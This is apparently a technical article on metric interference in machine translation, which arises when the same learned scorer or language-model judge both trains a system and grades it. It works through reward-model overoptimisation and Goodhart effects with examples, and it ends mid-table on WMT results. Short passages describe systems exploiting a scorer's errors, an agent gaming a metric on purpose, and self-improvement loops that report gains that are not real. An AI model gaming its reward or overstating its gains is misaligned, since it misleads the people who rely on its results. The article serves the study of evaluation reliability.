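# When the same learned scorer trains a model and measures its improvement

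## How one scorer comes to both train and grade a model

Developers of machine translation, automatic summarisation and chat assistants rely on programs that score the quality of a text. Many of these programs are now learned scorers, which are neural networks trained to predict the rating a person would give. Developers use learned scorers both to measure a system and to push it toward outputs that score well, and they often use the same scorer for both. For example, a team tunes a translation system to raise its score on COMET, a widely used learned scorer for translation, then reports that the system's COMET score rose on a test set.

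In *Translation with Thought*, a recent example, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a translation model with a reward that added together COMET and BLEU, an older word-matching metric. Their results tables rank systems by "Quality", the average of BLEU, COMET and CometKiwi. Two of these three metrics were therefore part of the training reward, and the third, CometKiwi, is from the same family as COMET. The paper states both formulas, and the practice is common, but readers still have to work out how much of a lead in "Quality" reflects better translation.

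### Ratings by people, and what they cost

Translation researchers treat human judgement as the standard. Most public ratings come from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, whose organisers run competitions between systems and pay people to rate the outputs. The simplest protocol is direct assessment, in which a rater, usually not an expert, rates each translation from 0 to 100.

In the more demanding Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) method, professional translators mark every error in a segment (a sentence or a paragraph) and label each with a category, such as accuracy or fluency, and a severity. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) set the weights that many later projects adopted: 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor one, 0.1 for a minor punctuation error, and 25 for a passage too garbled to analyse. Raters in that study marked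 at most five errors per segment, so scores ranged from 0 for a perfect translation to 25 for the worst.

Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) proposed a cheaper protocol, ESA, in *Error Span Annotation*. The rater marks error spans as major or minor without categorizing them, then scores the whole segment from 0 to 100 with the marked errors still in view. Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompts*, describe MQM and ESA as the de facto gold standards of the WMT campaigns.

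Human evaluation with either MQM or ESA takes time. In the trial that introduced ESA, the median annotation time, averaged across annotators, was 49 seconds a paragraph for MQM and 34 for ESA. The trial set held 2,691 translated paragraphs in one language pair, so one MQM pass would take about 37 hours, and the MQM experts earned twice the ordinary translator's wage. That is manageable for a yearly competition but too slow and expensive for daily development, as Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020) complained in *BLEURT*. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* about regular benchmarking when strong new models come out every month.

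Having people rate every output during a training run would take too long. *Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a translation system that needed 64 new translations scored at every training update. At 49 seconds per translation, one MQM annotator would need about 52 minutes for each update.

### From matching words to predicting ratings

The first automatic metrics compared strings. BLEU counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with a reference, a human translation of the same text. chrF does the same with character sequences, and ROUGE is the usual equivalent for summaries. All three take very little compute, but they score a correct translation too low when its wording differs from the reference. This weakness became more serious as systems improved and their outputs moved further from literal phrasing.

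A learned scorer such as BLEURT replaces the counting with regression. Each of its training examples contains a reference text, a candidate text and a human rating y. A pretrained language model called BERT turns the two texts into a vector v, and a final layer turns the vector into a predicted rating, ŷ = Wv + b. Training adjusts all the weights to minimize the average of (y − ŷ)² over the rated examples. A few thousand ratings can be enough, because BERT has already learned a lot about language, and Sellam and colleagues also train it on millions of artificially damaged sentences before using the human ratings.

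*COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) introduced a scorer the same year that takes the source text as input, along with the system's output and the reference. A multilingual encoder maps the source, output and reference to vectors s, h and r in a common space. The regressor receives h and r, the element-wise products h⊙s and h⊙r, and the absolute differences |h − s| and |h − r|. The products and differences indicate how far the output lies from the source and the reference. Training again minimizes squared error against a human rating. Another version learns from pairs of translations in which people preferred one to the other. Training pulls the preferred translation closer to the source and the reference than the other translation, by at least a set margin. Reward models for chat assistants usually learn from pairs too, using people's choices between two answers.

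Such a scorer predicts how people would rate a text, and its training supports those predictions only for text that resembles the rated examples. Sellam and colleagues recognized early that as translation systems improve, a scorer fitted to ratings from 2015 may not be able to tell apart the best systems of 2019. Tuning a system on the scorer's output can also move its translations away from the text that people rated.

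Most language-model judges are not fitted to human ratings. Instead, a developer gives a general-purpose model written instructions, often adapted from the guidelines for human raters, and the model returns a number or a list of errors. The GEMBA family includes judges of both types. AutoMQM asks for error spans and severities, which a formula then converts into an MQM score. The distinction between judges and fitted metrics has become less clear, since some teams fine-tune their judges on MQM ratings, and xCOMET, a fitted metric, outputs error spans as well as a score. Judges appeal to developers largely because of their price, and Popov and colleagues put the cost of their strongest judges at about a twentieth of expert annotation. In *Hy-MT3*, the Tencent Hunyuan Team (2026) used the average score from two language-model judges as its primary metric, saying it needed a method "both to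 measure progress and to guide model development".

Some scorers need a reference translation, while others score a translation from the source text alone, which is called quality estimation (QE). CometKiwi is the QE member of the COMET family. Since its 2024 version, Google's MetricX, another regression model, has handled both cases with one set of weights, because its developers leave the reference out of part of the training data. The distinction matters for training because references exist for only a limited amount of text, whereas a QE scorer can grade a system's translation of any source sentence.

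*Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (Zouhar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) explains that most metrics score one segment at a time and that developers average these scores over a test set to compare whole systems. Researchers call comparisons of individual segment scores "segment-level" and comparisons of whole systems "system-level".

### How a scorer shapes a system

The mildest use is filtering training data. A developer scores a large pool of translated sentence pairs and discards those with low scores, as Wang and colleagues did with xCOMET. In *TranslateGemma Technical Report*, the Google Translate Research Team (2026) went further by generating new translations and using a scorer to choose among them. A larger model wrote 128 translations of each chosen source sentence, and the team trained on those that the QE form of MetricX-24 scored highest. The team had also used MetricX to choose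 the source sentences. It kept those where a randomly sampled translation outscored the model's default translation by the widest margin, expecting these sentences to gain most from the 128 attempts.

In preference tuning, the scorer labels pairs of outputs. *RL from Teacher-Model Refinement* (2025) includes a simple example among its comparison systems. Reference-free COMET scores two translations of each sentence, labelling the higher-scoring one "positive" and the other "negative". Direct preference optimisation then trains the model to make the positive translation more probable relative to the negative one. The paper's results table also reports performance in COMET points.

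Wang and colleagues use a more elaborate version with a language-model judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The system being trained writes eight translations of a sentence, and the judge scores each from 0 to 100. The team then makes four pairs, matching the best translation with the worst, the second best with the second worst, and so on. The wider the gap between a pair's scores, the larger the target margin between the two translations in training. After training, the team had no official human ratings to report because WMT had not yet released them, so it used DeepSeek-V4-Pro again, this time with a five-point rubric, to grade the test outputs.

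Reinforcement learning can use the score directly. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, write the objective for a single exchange as

J(θ) = E[R(q, a)],

where q is a prompt, a is the output that a model with weights θ generates for it, and R is the reward. Training changes θ to make the expected reward as large as possible. In GRPO, the algorithm Ye and colleagues used, the model produces a group of outputs for one prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each output's reward and divides by the standard deviation, then makes the above-average outputs more likely and the others less so. When R is a learned scorer, people's opinions enter this calculation only through the ratings that went into fitting R. Developers often mix several rewards. The TranslateGemma team combined MetricX-24 in QE form with a judge fine-tuned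 on MQM ratings, a second judge for naturalness, chrF, and a general-purpose reward model.

A scorer can also do its work after training is over. In best-of-N selection the system generates N candidates and outputs the one with the highest score, which normally calls for a QE scorer, since a user who wants a translation has no reference to offer. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding gets round the missing reference by using the candidates as references for one another. From a pool C it selects the candidate y with the largest value of

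(1/|C|) Σ M(x, y, y′),

where x is the source text, M is the metric and the sum runs over the candidates y′ in the pool. The winner is the translation that the metric places closest, on average, to all the rest.

These methods differ in optimisation pressure, which is how hard they push toward a high score. Natural measures of this pressure are N for best-of-N and, for a trained model, how far it has moved from its starting point.

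### Metric interference

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, named the resulting problem metric interference: the use of the same or related metrics both to tune a system and to evaluate it. Their definition starts from ordinary evaluation. Let h be a translation system, h(x) its output for source text x, and r a reference. The estimated quality is

q̂ = M(x, h(x), r).

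Here the output owes nothing to the metric. If M also helped to produce the output, the expression becomes

q̂ = M(x, h(x; M), r),

and M is now scoring something that already depends on M. The two appearances of M need not be the identical metric. Pombal and colleagues write the inner one as M′ and count it as interference whenever M′ and M have spurious correlations, that is, whenever their scores move together for reasons other than translation quality.

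Interference is direct when the metric is used to choose among outputs at test time, as in MBR decoding and best-of-N. It is indirect when the metric affects the output through the system's weights θ, so that the output is h(x; θ(M)), as in data filtering, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. The same operation can be either. Using MetricX to select a training example from 128 candidates is indirect interference, because the finished system still generates its own translations. It would have been direct if the team had used MetricX to select the translation a user receives. Pombal and colleagues expected direct interference to distort evaluation more, and they ran experiments on both kinds.

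The usual precaution is to evaluate with a held-out scorer, one that had no part in building the system. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) does this by selecting translations with CometKiwi and evaluating them with five other metrics and, for English to Japanese, human ratings under ESA. But one of the five, xCOMET, is related to CometKiwi. As Pombal and colleagues point out, changing the metric works only if the old and new metrics agree solely because both track human judgement. That is a strong assumption in translation, where most learned scorers have similar architectures and learned from similar data, largely the public WMT ratings. An error that both scorers share will raise both scores, so the held-out score will not reveal it.

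### Score, quality and size of gain

If a system tuned on COMET gets a higher COMET score on fresh text, it has acquired some general habit that raises COMET scores. This is useful to know, because training can fail or can succeed only on the sentences used in training. But the higher score does not show whether the translations got better, or by how much.

When the same learned scorer trains and grades a translation system, a higher score is weaker evidence of better translation, but the improvement may still be real. People adopted learned scorers because the scores track human ratings reasonably well, so a system trained to score higher may well translate better for that reason. But the score would also rise if the system had picked up a turn of phrase that the scorer overrates. Readers can't separate these two causes from the score alone, and most gains in practice are probably a mixture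 of both.

The size of the improvement is even harder to determine. Researchers have published conversions from COMET points to the share of cases in which people would prefer the higher-scoring system. Pombal and colleagues note that these conversions assume there is no interference, so they cannot simply be applied to a tuned system's two-point lead.

The TranslateGemma team published three kinds of evidence, which differ in strength. It reported scores on 55 language pairs from both MetricX-24, the scorer used in training, and COMET22, which was not used in the reinforcement learning. Both metrics learned from WMT's direct-assessment ratings, however, so they may share errors. The team also paid professional translators to rate outputs in ten language pairs using MQM.

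## Theory: how much of a score gain is a quality gain

Suppose a system writes several translations of one sentence. Each has a quality Q, the rating that careful human judges would give it on average. A learned scorer gives it a score M, which misses Q by some error E:

M = Q + E.

A developer who wants a high Q keeps the translation with the highest M. A translation can have the highest M because it is good or because the scorer overrates it, so on average the chosen translation is high on both Q and E. How much of the rise in M is a rise in Q depends on how widely Q and E each vary.

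### The best of sixteen candidates

In the simplest case, Q and E are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Their variances add, so M has variance 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The largest of 16 independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.77. If the system writes N = 16 candidates, the winner's score is therefore on average 1.41 × 1.77 ≈ 2.50 above the average candidate's.

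The expected quality of a candidate with score m is

m × Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(E)) = m/2,

so the winner's quality is only 1.25 above average. The other 1.25 is error, and half of the reported gain is real.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves this formula for reward models and shows that it holds approximately when the errors are not normally distributed but stay within a narrow range. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) traces the idea to the much older breeder's equation, which animal breeders use to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage their offspring will inherit.

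The share of the score gain that is a quality gain does not depend on N, the number of candidates. With 4 candidates the score rises by 1.46 and quality by 0.73, and with 128 they rise by about 3.7 and 1.8. Under these assumptions, more optimisation pressure increases quality, and the score overstates the gain by the same factor for every N.

Hu and Tang checked the formula on language models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions. Hu and Tang picked the one with the highest accuracy on a small set of questions, then measured its accuracy on other questions. Across nine settings, the formula predicted what share of the winner's advantage was real with an average error of 0.034 when they used the observed spread of true effects, and 0.064 when they assumed normal distributions. With 16 questions, the real share ranged from 1% to 51%.

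### Which correlation counts

When the error is unrelated to quality, Var(Q)/Var(M) equals the squared correlation between M and Q. In the example, the correlation is 0.71 and its square is 0.5. If the correlation were 0.9, the quality gain would be 81% of the score gain, and if it were 0.5, the share would be only 25%. This assumes that one extra point of quality adds one point to the score on average, so a scorer with a compressed scale needs rescaling first. If the error depends on quality, the share is Cov(Q, M)/Var(M), which can be higher or lower than the squared correlation.

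The relevant correlation is the one among candidates for the same input, since selection compares only those. In Landesberg (2026), *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the dataset's reference scores over all answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Most of the variance, 74% for the judge and 81% for the reference, lay between prompts. Some prompts drew poor answers from every system, and giving all of those answers low scores raises a judge's overall correlation without making it any better at choosing among them.

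Squaring a correlation of 0.47 suggests that 22% of a best-of-N gain would be real, while squaring 0.27 gives 7%. Landesberg found that the judge captured 21% of the improvement that always choosing the best answer would give, but did not directly measure how much of the judge's score gain was real. The normal model predicts that the captured fraction will equal the correlation, 27%, which is fairly close to the measured 21%. Ties probably explain some of the shortfall, because the judge used only about 20 distinct scores and gave both answers the same score in two thirds of the compared pairs.

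### A held-out scorer with some of the same errors

Now let a held-out scorer rate the sixteen-candidate winner. Its score is H = Q + F, where F also has variance 1 and has a correlation of 0.5 with E. The winner's E is 1.25 above average, and F follows it at half the rate, so H rises by

1.25 + 0.5 × 1.25 ≈ 1.87.

That is closer to the truth than 2.50, but it still overstates the quality gain by half. The held-out scorer would give the correct value of 1.25 if the errors were uncorrelated, and 2.50 if their correlation were 1, which would make it useless as a check.

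In this example, the gap between the two scorers also understates how much the training scorer exaggerated. The gap is about 0.6, while the true exaggeration is 1.25. Two published score gains aren't enough to work out the quality gain, because the correlation between the scorers' errors is also unknown. One of these two unknowns has to be estimated separately, usually with human ratings. Assuming that the errors are independent is a poor default for scorers as closely related as those used in translation. Gao and colleagues give "substantial correlation" between reward models as a reason why their own results, which used one reward model in place of human judgement, might not carry over to real settings.

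### Scoring noise and scorer bias

Some of a scorer's error changes when it scores the same text again, and some of it stays. Writing ε for the scoring noise and B for the scorer bias gives

M = Q + B + ε.

A regression scorer such as COMET has fixed weights and gives the same text the same score each time, so practically all of its error is bias. Language-model judges usually sample their answers and can be quite noisy. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that over 50 rounds of scoring, measurement error made up 42% of the variance in GPT-4o-mini's scores and 23% in GPT-4.1-mini's.

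Suppose noise and bias each supply half of the error variance in the sixteen-candidate example. The developer picks the winner and scores it again with the same judge. The second score has new noise, which averages zero, but the winner's quality and bias are unchanged. The second score therefore averages 1.87 above the typical candidate, while the winner's true quality averages 1.25 above. This matches the result for the held-out scorer above, because a second call to the same judge works like a different scorer that shares the bias.

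The developer could also average many calls per candidate before choosing. This removes the noise and raises the winner's quality to 1.44 above average instead of 1.25. But the score still rises by 2.16, so a third of the reported gain is error that further calls can't reduce.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, found this pattern in 12 judges that graded 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English, at least three times each. One or two calls were enough for a reproducible score, but even with more calls the judges were less accurate than a second trained rater on three of the four English essay sets. Sunkavalli concludes that "replication sharpens a biased number". *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found judges with self-agreement above 0.95 that were still severely biased toward answers in a particular position. High self-agreement doesn't rule out such a bias, since a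 judge that always picked the answer shown first would agree with itself perfectly.

A bias that is the same for every text does not distort a comparison. The harshest and most lenient of Sunkavalli's judges were 219 points apart on a 1,000-point scale, but constant harshness cancels out when the same version of a judge scores a system before and after tuning. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of model versions and found that severity shifted in every pair, in one case by 133 points. A developer who scored the baseline before such an update and the tuned system after it could report a large gain or loss that came only from the change in the judge.

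### Choosing and evaluating with the same scores

A developer who has already collected several scores per candidate may want to use the same scores to choose the winner and estimate its value. *Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) shows when this is possible without bias.

The example has three columns of scores and one row per candidate. The method uses two columns to choose a winner and the third to evaluate it. It repeats this so that each column is used once for evaluation, then averages the three evaluation scores to get the estimate. Each winner is evaluated on a column that wasn't used to choose it, so lucky scores in the other two columns don't carry over into the evaluation.

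Suppose translation A scores 9, 6 and 6, and translation B scores 6, 7 and 7. A has the higher average, so a developer who reused the scores would report 7. With the rotation, A wins on columns 1 and 2 and scores 6 on column 3. B wins on columns 2 and 3 and scores 6 on column 1. A wins on columns 3 and 1 and scores 6 on column 2. The estimate is therefore 6, lower than 7 because A's lead depended on a single 9. One table is weak evidence, but the rotation gives the right answer on average over many tables.

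However, it gives the right answer for a developer who chooses using two scores, and this developer wants to use all three. Shah and Li prove that this restriction is unavoidable for any estimate that has to work without knowing how the scores are distributed. With K independent scores per candidate, those scores can give an exactly unbiased estimate for a selector that uses J of them only if J is less than K.

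The smallest case shows why. Two candidates each get one yes/no score, and the selector picks the candidate with the higher score, breaking ties with a coin flip. Candidate A gets a yes with probability p, and candidate B never does. A wins with probability (1 + p)/2 and is worth p when it wins, so the selector's average value is p/2 + p²/2. The average of any estimate computed from one yes/no answer is linear in p, so it cannot equal this value for every p. In general, the average of an estimate computed from K answers can contain powers of p only up to K, while the average value of a selector that uses J answers contains the power J + 1.

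An easy solution is to choose the winner using all K scores and then get one fresh score for it. Developers may also accept a little bias. As K grows, the worst-case squared error of Shah and Li's unbiased estimate falls in proportion to 1/√K, while estimates that allow some bias can achieve a rate of 1/K.

These methods all estimate the average score the judge would give the winner. If that average differs from quality as humans judge it, neither the rotation nor the fresh score will reveal the difference. Shah and Li also simulated scores with a component that stayed with each candidate from call to call, much as scorer bias does. When the correlation between calls was 0.4, the rotation overstated the winner's value by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1.

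Fresh evaluation works well, however, when the errors are noise. The scores in Hu and Tang's experiments were plain accuracy, so the only error came from the small sample of questions. Testing the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average overstatement and reduced the typical error in the estimated gain from 15.5 points to 5.7.

### How quality can fall

In the model used so far, a higher score always means higher expected quality. The score may greatly overstate the gain, but further optimisation never lowers expected quality. Gao and colleagues saw quality rise and then fall as they optimised against reward models, and they point out that independent, normal error can't produce such a curve.

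Something else must be going on, which researchers usually discuss as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms that this sentence covers.

In the worked example, selecting for a high score also selects for error, an effect called regressional Goodhart. It occurs whenever a metric is imperfect, and it is the mildest kind of Goodhart effect. *Embedded Agency* (2019) advises readers to "just use Bayes", which here means multiplying the reported gain by the real share.

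Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation reaches outputs unlike those on which the metric and the goal were correlated. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. The metric may be a simplification that was accurate enough for ordinary cases, like a straight line fitted to a short piece of a curve. Or the relationship may change past some point, as when the wind exceeds what an instrument can measure and the readings come out too low. Gao and colleagues give an example for reward models. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model learns to reward length, and a system tuned on it will keep lengthening its answers after length has stopped helping. They expect extremal Goodhart to be the main cause of the falls in quality they measured.

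In causal Goodhart, someone changes the metric without changing the thing that made it informative. Informative answers tend to be both long and good. Padding an answer adds length but no information, so it raises the score without improving quality. Unlike the extremal case, this doesn't require unusual outputs, since padding a short answer to ordinary length is enough.

Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent that has its own goals and exploits the metric. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this, but warned that the curves they measured might not hold for more capable models.

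### Heavy-tailed error

Quality can also stop rising if large errors become rare too slowly, even if the error is independent of quality. Under a normal distribution, large errors become rare very fast. The tail of a heavy-tailed distribution shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve, so an enormous error is unusual but can realistically occur.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, compare several error distributions for a quality that lies between 0 and 1. With exponential error, quality rises as selection becomes stricter, then levels off. With power-law error, which has a heavy tail, quality rises and then falls back to the average of unselected candidates. Once the selection threshold is high enough, a candidate needs a large error to pass it. Poor candidates need the largest errors, and under a power law those that pass also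 tend to exceed the threshold by the most. Among the top scorers, a higher score then goes with lower quality.

This makes an ordinary correlation much less reassuring. For errors of this kind, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that a scorer with a correlation of 0.99 can safely pick out the top 14% of candidates but no smaller group. Best-of-16 keeps roughly the top 6%, so by their estimate it needs a correlation above 0.99. Picking the top 1% would take a correlation of 0.99995.

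Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove similar results for tuned language models when the error is independent of quality. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than quality's, raising the score threshold eventually returns quality to where it started. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper bound, quality grows without limit.

Their main result is that, with heavy-tailed error, penalising a model in training for moving away from its starting point may not help. Developers often use this penalty and measure the distance by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the original and tuned models give to each output. A tuned model could behave like the original except that, with probability c/t, it produces an output with a reward above t. These rare outputs add about c to the average reward. As t grows, they become so rare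 that the KL divergence shrinks toward zero, and average quality need be no better than the original model's.

The evidence so far suggests that real scorers don't have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha, on tens of thousands of random or model-written texts. The rewards looked close to normally distributed, apart from one ambiguous case with random text, and a targeted search for extreme rewards found only modest ones. However, the models were small by current standards, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts. Many judges also score on a fixed scale such as 0 to 100, which rules out unlimited errors.

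If the tails are light, independent error can't explain why quality falls. Kwa and colleagues conclude that error and quality probably depend on each other, and they give an example in which this dependence makes quality fall. Quality follows a standard normal distribution. The scorer makes no error on outputs whose quality is below −1 or above 1, and normally distributed errors with a variance of 4 on those in between. Its error averages zero at every level of quality, but a very high score nearly always belongs to an output of middling quality with a large positive error. Average quality is about 0.74 among outputs that score above 1, but only 0.34 among those that score above 3.

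El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case, in which the tail of the error is heaviest for the worst outputs. Harder selection then lowers average quality without limit, even though the error again averages zero and has the same variance at every quality level. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) develops a general theory without the independence assumption.

### The gain as evidence

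A reader of a results table sees only the score gain and wants to know whether quality rose. Bayes' rule says to multiply the prior odds by the likelihood ratio,

P(this gain | quality rose) / P(this gain | quality did not rise).

For best-of-N selection the ratio can be worked out. The winner among 16 candidates scores 1.77 standard deviations above average whenever the scores are normal, and it makes no difference what the scores measure. Take a useless scorer whose output is all error, with the same variance of 2 as before. Its winner also scores 2.50 above average. The likelihood ratio is exactly 1, so the gain is no evidence of better quality. Any confidence that the winner is a better translation has to come from earlier knowledge that the scorer tracks quality. Other measurements of the winner do separate the two cases:

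| Measurement of the winner | Average rise if half the selector's variance is quality | Average rise if the selector's score is all error |
|---|---|---|
| The selector's own score | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Held-out scorer, error correlation 0.5 | 1.87 | 0.88 |
| Unbiased human ratings | 1.25 | 0 |

The held-out scorer is useful here only if its errors are known to differ enough from the selector's. If they matched the useless selector's errors completely, the held-out score would rise by 1.77 without any improvement in quality, and that rise is hard to tell from one of 1.87.

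Training, unlike selection, can fail to raise the score, so the likelihood ratio for a score gain can differ from 1. As a made-up example, suppose that the training score rises in 95% of the projects that improve quality and in 80% of those that don't. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.2, and a reader who was 50% confident that quality had improved would become 54% confident after seeing the gain. If a human evaluation finds improvement in 80% of the first group and 5% of the second, its ratio is 16, and the same reader would become 94% confident after seeing a positive result.

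Hu and Tang describe self-improvement loops that keep a change only if it scores better than the current version, so every accepted change comes with a reported gain. They prove that if all the proposed changes are equally harmful, and each round uses fresh questions, quality drifts downward while the loop keeps reporting improvements. In practice the results were less extreme but still poor. When Qwen3.5-4B refined an already competent instruction, using 16 questions for selection, the reported gains on two classification tasks were 12.5 and 14.1 points, but accuracy on unused questions changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. With 256 questions, the reported gains were smaller, at 5.4 and 3.3 points, of which 4.3 and 1.8 were real.

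## Correlation studies: agreement with people on systems and on single outputs

How much of a score gain is real depends on the correlation between score and quality. Nearly all published values of that correlation come from studies with the same design, called meta-evaluation. Researchers collect translations of the same texts by many systems, pay people to rate them, score them with the metric, and measure how closely the scores follow the ratings. WMT runs such a study every year as a competition between metrics, using the translations and human ratings from its competition between translation systems.

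*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) covers 48 scorers and 16 language pairs, with around 20 translation systems per pair. Raters used ESA for 14 pairs, with two independent ratings per translation, and MQM for the other two. *In the Blind* (2026) reports 102,060 rated items and 561,481 marked error spans from 48 translation systems in the 2026 human evaluation.

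A metric's result depends not only on the metric but also on choices the organisers make before anyone computes a correlation. In 2025 they picked source texts that a model predicted would be hard to translate, and used automatic metrics to help decide which systems people would rate. They collected ratings only for the half of the texts where the systems' translations differed most. For 2026, WMT (2026) announced that raters would see three translations at a time, and that any reference would be either machine output that people had corrected or a "pseudo-reference" that software had selected.

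### Agreement on systems

For a system-level comparison, researchers average each system's human ratings and, separately, its metric scores. The traditional statistic is Pearson's correlation, the covariance of the two averages across systems divided by the product of their standard deviations. It equals 1 when the pairs of averages lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation.

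One very bad system can produce a high Pearson correlation by itself. Suppose people give five systems average ratings of 80, 81, 82, 83 and 84, and the metric gives the same systems 83, 80, 82, 84 and 81. The correlation is 0. Adding a broken system that gets 40 from both raises the correlation to 0.99, although the metric still cannot rank the five systems that anyone would consider using. *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026) credits Mathur and colleagues with demonstrating this sensitivity to outliers in 2020.

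WMT's metrics competition then used pairwise accuracy from 2021 to 2023, which is the share of system pairs for which the metric and the human ratings agree on the better system. In the example, pairwise accuracy is 5 out of 10 for the five good systems, no better than chance, and 10 out of 15 with the broken system included. An outlier still raises the metric's score, but much less.

A weakness of pairwise accuracy is that it treats every human ordering as fact. If two systems are practically equal, chance decides which of them has the higher average rating, and the metric gains or loses a full point for matching it. Soft pairwise accuracy (SPA), which Thompson and colleagues introduced in 2024, compares degrees of certainty instead. For N systems,

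SPA = (2 / N(N − 1)) Σ (1 − |p_h(i, j) − p_m(i, j)|),

where the sum runs over all pairs of systems i and j. The number p_h(i, j) is a one-sided p-value from the human ratings. It is near 0 when they clearly favour system i, near 1 when they clearly favour j, and 0.5 when they favour neither. The number p_m(i, j) is the same thing for the metric's scores. To get a p-value, Lavie and colleagues randomly swapped the two systems' scores on individual segments 1,000 times and checked how often the swapped data gave a lead as large as the real one.

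Suppose the human ratings clearly favour system A, with p_h = 0.02, and the metric favours it weakly, with p_m = 0.30. The metric scores 0.72, where pairwise accuracy would have given it 1. If the ratings show no difference (p_h = 0.50) and the metric strongly favours A (p_m = 0.01), it scores 0.51. A scorer that gave every system the same average would have a p-value of 0.5 for every pair and so would always score at least 0.5, which makes an SPA slightly above 0.5 very poor.

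Pairwise accuracy and SPA give similar results in practice. Lavie and colleagues computed both for every scorer, and most values differed by less than 0.01. But SPA distinguished the scorers better, separating them into 20 significantly different groups, while pairwise accuracy found only 10.

### Agreement on single outputs

At the segment level, WMT compares pairs of translations of the same source text. Comparing translations of different sources would reward a scorer for recognising difficult texts, which is what raised the overall correlation of Landesberg's judge. A metric's accuracy is the share of pairs on which it agrees with people, either by preferring the same translation or by giving a tie when people rate both the same.

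Metrics such as COMET almost never give two different translations the same score, so they would be marked wrong on nearly every pair that people tied. WMT therefore calibrates ties by finding, for each metric, the threshold ε that gives the highest accuracy when all score differences smaller than ε count as ties. This calibration can turn a small difference into a tie, but it can't recover an order from two identical scores, which language-model judges often give.

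In 2026 the competition replaced this statistic with Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP), from *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025). For each pair of translations of the same source, PDP takes the difference in human ratings and the difference in metric scores. It then computes Pearson's correlation between the two sets of differences. Unlike accuracy, PDP gives a metric more credit for getting large differences right than small ones.

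### Why the two levels differ

A metric can compare systems well even if it compares single translations poorly. Suppose the systems in a study differ in average quality with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the quality of each system's translations varies around its average with a standard deviation of 1. The metric's score is the true quality plus an error with a standard deviation of 2, independent for every translation. The human ratings are exact and cover 400 segments per system.

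For single translations, quality has a variance of 0.04 + 1 = 1.04 and the score has a variance of 1.04 + 4 = 5.04. The segment-level correlation is

√(1.04 / 5.04) ≈ 0.45.

Averaging over 400 segments divides the variance of the error by 400, which leaves 0.01. It also divides the variance between individual translations by 400, leaving 0.0025, but has no effect on the 0.04 between systems. The system-level correlation is therefore

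√(0.0425 / 0.0525) ≈ 0.90.

Now give each system an additional error of its own, which is the same for all of its translations and has a standard deviation of 0.2 across systems. Optimisation can cause such an error, for instance when a system has picked up a phrasing that the metric overrates. This adds 0.04 to the variance of the score at both levels. Next to 5.04 that is almost nothing, and the segment-level correlation stays at 0.45. Next to 0.0525 it is a lot, and the system-level correlation falls to √(0.0425 / 0.0925) ≈ 0.68. More segments barely help:

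| Error in the metric | Segment-level correlation | System level, 400 segments | System level, 4,000 segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent for each translation | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| The same, plus a constant error for each system | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

Averaging removes only independent errors. A large test set can make a metric with a constant error look precise, but the error remains, and a segment-level study would hardly have detected it.

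The example is also more favorable to the metric than the case of a developer who has tuned one system on it. In the example, constant errors are as likely to lower a system's score as to raise it, whereas tuning on a metric pushes the error upward. If only one system in a study of 20 has such an error, the study may still report a high correlation, because that system appears in 19 of the 190 pairs. A metric that got all 19 wrong would lose only a tenth of its pairwise accuracy, but those are the pairs that matter to a developer who wants to know whether tuning helped.

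### The WMT results of 2024, 2025 and 2026

In 2024, the main comparison used MQM ratings for three language pairs. Learned metrics ranked above BLEU and chrF, and the organisers found no particular problem with using fitted metrics to score translations by language models.

The 2025 results were less favourable to fitted metrics. The table shows selected results, averaged over the 14 language pairs that had references. YiSi-1 compares a translation with a reference using a language model's word vectors, and was not trained on human ratings. The two "sentinels" are fitted models used to check the test itself. Sentinel-src is given only the source text and sentinel-cand only the translation, so both deliberately lack information they need, and a good result for either would mean the test was flawed.

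| Scorer | Type | SPA, all systems | SPA, without systems likely to be tuned on metrics | Segment-level accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Language-model judge | 0.849 | 0.840 | 0.489 |
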